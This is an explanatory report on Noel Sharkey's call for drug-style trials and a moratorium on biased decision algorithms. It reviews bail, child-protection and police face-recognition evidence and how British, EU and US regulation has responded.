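This result doesn't prove that the score is unbiased. The trial measured whether showing the score to a judge changed racial differences. A biased score that judges mostly ignored would produce the same result, and so would a neutral score in a court that already treated black people more harshly. But the effect on decisions probably matters most to a county deciding whether to buy the software.

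A medicine with these results would not get a licence. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that Dane County would provide the score for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020, even though researchers still had two years of follow-up to do.

### Where algorithms differ from drugs

How a judge uses an algorithm's score in one case can depend on whether the judge saw scores in other cases, whereas a drug's effect on one patient rarely depends on what the doctor gave the previous patient. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that only one judge took part in the Dane County study they examined, and saw the score in about half of the cases. A judge who likes to be consistent might ignore a score that appears only sometimes, but start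 relying on it once it appears every time. The trial would then underestimate the effect of showing it in every case. Researchers can deal with this by recruiting many judges and showing the score to some in most cases and to others in few, but that makes the trial bigger and harder to organise.

Results from one place may also not apply in another. In Dane County, the recommendations tended to be harsher than the judge. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of the same assessment in four Utah counties, with 9,855 cases, where the judges tended to be harsher than the recommendations. Utah judges who had not seen the score demanded cash bail against a recommendation of release in 52.7% of cases, and released someone against the recommendation in only 5%. They decided from paper files, without a hearing, and the formula that turns scores into recommendations varies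 from place to place. Drug trials have a milder version of this problem, since a medicine tested on adults may not suit children. The usual solution is to limit approval to the people and settings in the trial. That works for algorithms too, though it requires many trials.

The most obvious difference is that a developer can replace a model overnight, whereas a pill keeps its formula after approval. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running experiments on language models, and found that models sometimes changed during a study. One remedy they report is to keep a fixed version for the experiment, which Kelly and colleagues also recommend. A regulator could license only that version and require new evidence for each major update.

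Requiring a new trial after every update would slow down improvements, including repairs to bias. But unlike a drug maker, a software developer can run the new version on the stored cases from the old trial and see within hours whose scores have changed. If hardly any scores have changed, a new trial seems unnecessary. If many have, someone has to test again how judges or recruiters react to them, because the stored cases can't show that.

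### Compared with what?

In a trial of a decision algorithm, the control is usually a person, who may be more biased than the software. This is a serious objection to Sharkey's moratorium, because if an algorithm is halted, people still have to make its decisions, such as who gets bail.

The clearest example comes from child protection. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomised whether American social workers could consult a risk score when deciding which reported families to investigate, in a sample of 4,681. Workers who couldn't see the score investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even after allowing for risk. Access to the score significantly reduced investigations of low-scoring Black children, with no detectable increase in harm to them. It also reduced injury-related hospital admissions by 21% among all the children. Black children made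 up only 4% of the sample, so the racial result needs repeating, but halting use of the score in the county studied would probably have done harm.

The evidence from elsewhere is less favourable to software. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the Dane County data and found that the score had not made the judge's decisions more accurate. Following its recommendations automatically would have made them worse, in particular by requiring cash bail from more people who would not have committed a crime. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that human recruiters on a real recruitment platform drew up candidate lists that were fairer by gender than the software's, especially when the recruiters took more time.

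A general halt would help some people and harm others. A defender of the halt could reply that drug regulators accept this too, since they withhold promising drugs until the evidence is in, and some patients suffer for it. That reply is fair for new software but weaker for software already in use, because withdrawing it is also a change with unknown effects. A biased product can also affect more people than a prejudiced recruiter at a single firm, because it can affect applicants at every firm that buys it.

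A complete halt would also prevent some of the trials Sharkey wanted. Véliz's design requires an employer to act on the algorithm's scores in one group. Drug law permits comparable trials by letting researchers give unlicensed medicines to volunteers under supervision, and Sharkey's moratorium would need a similar exception. For systems already in use, a regulator could also order the halt in a random half of cases. This would protect fewer people at first but would show whether stopping the software reduced discrimination.

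## How was the call received, and have public bodies acted on it?

Journalists repeated Sharkey's call, but hardly anyone seems to have responded to it. Some public bodies have since moved towards testing decision algorithms, and a few have stopped using one, usually because of a lawsuit or a bad test result. None appears to have acted because of his call.

Computing and FEED mostly restated the Guardian interview. Sharkey also appeared on the BBC technology programme Digital Planet on 17 December 2019. According to the programme summary in ivy.fm's *Podcasts about Noel Sharkey*, he wanted a halt to these algorithmic decisions "until it can be properly regulated". Regulation is an easier condition to meet than removing bias or getting a clean test result on hundreds of thousands of people, though the quoted wording is probably the producer's.

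The British government, Google, Microsoft and other researchers do not seem to have replied publicly. Britain held a general election that month, which probably made a reply less likely.

Computing reported the call alongside a warning from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, who had said a month earlier that most products sold as AI were "snake oil". He was especially doubtful about software that predicts reoffending or job performance. He objected that such software doesn't work, whereas Sharkey objected mainly that it is biased. If Narayanan was right, many of the systems on Sharkey's list would fail a drug-style trial because they are ineffective, whether or not they are biased.

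### Similar proposals

Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg suggested drug-style trials for algorithms in Wired's *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials* (2019), four months before Sharkey did. Nitzberg was executive director of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which called the idea an "FDA for algorithms" in *Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms* (2019).

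Groth and Nitzberg were worried about news feeds. They argued that software that learns from people's clicks also changes their tastes and pushes them towards extremes. Developers normally check only that the code runs as expected, which Groth and Nitzberg compared to checking a drug for contaminants without testing its active ingredients. They wanted a public body to simulate a system's effects on society before allowing its release, first to a small group of users and then to everyone.

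This proposal is more complete than Sharkey's in some ways. It includes a regulator and would exempt minor software from the full review, much as the FDA regulates food supplements less strictly than medicines. But the outcome is much harder to measure, because there is no obvious way to count a loss of civility as a tester can count the innocent people a camera flags.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, later drew on the FDA's example to argue that regulators need to assess the risks of AI systems together with whether they work. It said AI policy has concentrated on risk and neglected whether the systems work, as Sharkey's pass mark also does. The institute also valued the FDA's power to make companies hand over information, including internal documents, which the agency analyses independently.

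AI Now thought the comparison with drugs was flawed. A drug trial has an agreed end point, but the makers of general-purpose AI often make no specific claim that anyone could test. Doctors have a duty to their patients and act as a second check on bad drugs, and AI has no equivalent profession. The people who use a decision algorithm are also often not the people it affects. This last difference seems the most important for Sharkey's examples, because a patient who distrusts a new pill can usually refuse it, while a job applicant may not know that software is scoring her. If anything, this strengthens the case for testing before release.

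Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, objected to the version of the call that Carissa Véliz published in Harvard Business Review. He called its headline misleading because developers already test AI repeatedly for accuracy and bias. He thought Véliz really wanted regulation and should have called it that. He didn't oppose regulation, but he wanted it to be proportionate and aimed at harm in specific applications, not copied from medicine.

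Sharkey openly asked for "strict regulation", so the complaint about labelling doesn't apply to him, but the request for proportion does, because he wanted to halt every decision algorithm whatever its record. The history of British police software suggests that Downes was half right to claim that AI is already tested.

### Two halts and a court ruling

In August 2020 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, stopped using software that sorted visa applications into red, amber and green according to risk. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, had challenged the software in court because it used applicants' nationality. The department conceded before the court heard the case.

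Sharkey had asked for halts like this one, but it didn't require a trial of the software. The software counted some nationalities as riskier, which was enough to show that it treated them differently, and the dispute was over whether that was lawful.

The same month, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully. Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars* recalls the case, which was brought by Edward Bridges, whose face the cameras had probably scanned in Cardiff. One of the court's grounds was that the force had never done enough to find out whether the software was biased, although British public bodies have a legal duty to consider equality. The court did not find that the software was biased.

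This comes fairly close to Sharkey's burden of proof, but the burden falls on the police who use the software rather than the company that makes it. The College of Policing then advised forces to set the match threshold carefully, but Liberty Investigates noted that no law specified which threshold or technology they should use.

A government review of algorithmic bias that November recommended mitigating bias rather than halting the use of algorithms, and more openness about the algorithms that public bodies use in significant decisions. It also concluded that bias in algorithms could not be separated from bias in decision-making generally, which is a reason not to assume that people would be less biased without the software.

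Amsterdam later came closer than any British body to the kind of testing Sharkey called for. The city built a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation. An early version wrongly flagged too many applicants who weren't Dutch, so the developers adjusted the training data. In a live pilot in 2023, the adjusted model was instead biased against Dutch applicants and women. The city abandoned it, and journalists published a detailed account in 2025.

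The pilot involved far fewer people than the "hundreds of thousands" Sharkey called for, but was still big enough to expose the problem. It also shows why testing on old data isn't enough, because the developers had apparently fixed the bias before the model was tried on new applicants.

### The police database

Britain's largest case concerns the software that police use to search custody photographs in the Police National Database. By late 2025 they were running around 25,000 searches a month on some 19 million images, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the National Physical Laboratory's test. The policing minister later told Parliament when officials had learned of the bias, in an answer published as Jones (2026), in *Police*. Together with documents obtained by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, these accounts give the following sequence:

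| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The Home Office adds face searches to the database |
| 2021 | It upgrades the software |
| 2022 | Its own tests find more false positives for women than men, and differences by race |
| Winter 2023 | It commissions an independent test |
| March 2024 | The laboratory shares its first findings of bias |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs learn of the bias and order a higher threshold |
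| October 2024 | They reverse the order; ministers first hear of the bias |
| April 2025 | The laboratory delivers its final report |
| December 2025 | The Home Office publishes the results |

So Downes was right that organisations test their software. The Home Office had evidence of bias in 2022 and much better evidence in March 2024. It lacked an outside authority that had to see the results and could act on them. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, had been in regular contact with the department but learned of the bias only days before publication. Its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing" in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

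In October 2024, police chiefs dropped the higher threshold after forces complained. It had greatly reduced the bias, but it had also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is about 10,500 fewer searches with anything to follow up.

The strength of the forces' argument depends on how many of the lost leads were correct. In the National Physical Laboratory's tests, a threshold of 0.9 removed the false positives and still found most of the people who were in the database. If the higher police setting performed similarly, most of the lost leads must have been wrong. But the laboratory used mostly good photographs, while police often search with stills from security cameras, on which a high threshold may miss many more of the right people. Police went back to the old setting when they could instead have used each threshold for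 a random half of their searches and counted how many leads proved correct.

The Home Office and the police chiefs would not tell Liberty Investigates which threshold was in use. But the Home Office's summary put the rate of correct matches at the police setting at over 99%, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower in the laboratory's results. At those thresholds, false positives were far more common for black and Asian people than for white people. The Home Office described this as bias in "a limited set of circumstances", which seems to understate the problem.

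Its main defence was that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every match. In November 2025 police chiefs knew of no reported wrongful arrests from these searches. Three months later, journalists revealed that police had arrested a man for a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he had never visited, after face recognition software confused him with another man of South Asian heritage. Wilding and Booth mentioned the case in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*.

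Police inspectors then found that the human check was unreliable. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a Guardian report from November, some investigators didn't know that a match was only intelligence and needed corroboration. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on matches and acted inappropriately. The inspectors also said the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

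### The replacement

The Home Office did test the next product before releasing it. The laboratory examined software from the French company Idemia, and the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reported that at some settings the software was highly accurate, with no significant variation between demographic groups. The test meets Sharkey's first demand better than anything else the British government has done.

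Even so, the Home Office later overstated the result by calling the new algorithm "without bias" in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The laboratory's method, set out in its report on the old software, treats a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, which makes a smaller test easier to pass.

The result also holds only at certain settings. In a March 2026 letter titled *Facial Recognition Technology*, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the home secretary whether police would have to use those settings. The Home Office had already written that police could consider changes to the national settings "as a matter of operational policy". This is roughly like approving a medicine at one dose and letting hospitals agree on another. Police had overridden a less biased setting once before.

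In December 2025 the Home Office expected the new software to be in operation during 2026, but by November 2026 it was promising that forces could start using it in 2027. By then it had known of the bias for more than two and a half years without withdrawing the old software. A medicines regulator can suspend a drug's licence while the company works on a better drug, but the Home Office both supplied the old software and decided whether it should stay in use.

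### The pause in Essex

Essex Police paused its use of live face recognition after a final deployment on 26 August 2025. It had begun using vans with the cameras in August 2024. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reported that critics later complained that the force's equality assessment relied entirely on tests of other companies' algorithms. The force replied that it had already commissioned two studies of its own system, which was made by the Israeli company Corsight.

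For the first study, University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past the cameras. The system recognised about half of those on the watchlist, and it was significantly more likely to recognise black people than others. It misidentified only six people, but four of them were black, while black people made up a quarter of the sample. By chance alone, four or more of the six would be black about 4% of the time.

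The main finding, that the software was best at recognising black faces, is the reverse of what Sharkey had warned about. It is still a kind of bias. Matt Bland, one of the researchers, pointed out that a black offender walking past the cameras was more likely to be caught than a white one. Some people may find that less troubling than stopping innocent people, but a trial that measured only false positives would have missed it.

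The National Physical Laboratory ran the second study and found a similar pattern that wasn't statistically significant. According to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the force responded to the two results by consulting the supplier, an ethics committee and the police chief scientific adviser, who recommended a threshold of 50 to 55, on a different scale from the database software's. Essex chose 55 and said in March 2026 that it was ready to resume.

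The force imposed a small-scale moratorium when it halted one product, had it tested again and set a condition for using it. But it had used the cameras for a year before the evidence arrived, and it judged the outcome itself. The national standard is also a weak test of bias. It requires fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces scanned, which a force could achieve even if every false alert concerned a black woman.

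### The law in late 2026

British, European and American lawmakers have given different answers to the questions Sharkey left open about who tests and who can stop a system:

| Rules | Who tests | When | Who can stop use |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK data protection law | The organisation using the system assesses its risks; no set test for bias | Before high-risk use | The ICO or a court |
| UK plan for police face recognition | Independent testers | Not yet settled | A court, at a new watchdog's request |
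| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mostly the maker | Before sale, with monitoring afterwards | National authorities |
| US Algorithmic Accountability Act (not passed) | The company | Before and during use | No dedicated licensing body; the Federal Trade Commission would enforce the duties |

The British plan for police technology is the closest to Sharkey's proposal. On 4 November 2026 the Home Office announced that this technology would need rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. In extreme cases, a new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) extends the planned rules to other public bodies that use such technology.

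These are still proposals. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed them in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked who would judge whether each technology works and whether the watchdog would have enough money. The Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new rules, was not yet before Parliament. The government had announced in January that it would increase the number of camera vans from 10 to 50, so most of the expansion may well come before the safeguards.

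For most other decisions about people in Britain, the law has moved away from Sharkey's position. He wanted humans to make every significant decision until somebody had validated the algorithms. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows organisations to automate significant decisions more freely than before, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as ethnicity or health. People must be able to find out about such a decision, contest it and have a human intervene. These safeguards help someone who suspects software has treated her unfairly, but they are less useful against bias because a single rejected applicant can't see how the system treated everyone else.

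The European Union's AI Act covers much of Sharkey's list, including software used in hiring, welfare, border control and courts. Makers of these "high-risk" systems must examine their data for bias and test the systems before selling them, and national authorities can order a product off the market. But most makers will certify their own products, so the Act still relies on the in-house testing that Sharkey distrusted. These duties were originally due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for these uses.

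Members of the US Congress introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in April 2019, eight months before Sharkey's interview. It would have required companies to assess their own high-risk systems for bias and correct what they found, under rules written by the Federal Trade Commission. Its sponsors have reintroduced it several times, but Congress has never passed it.
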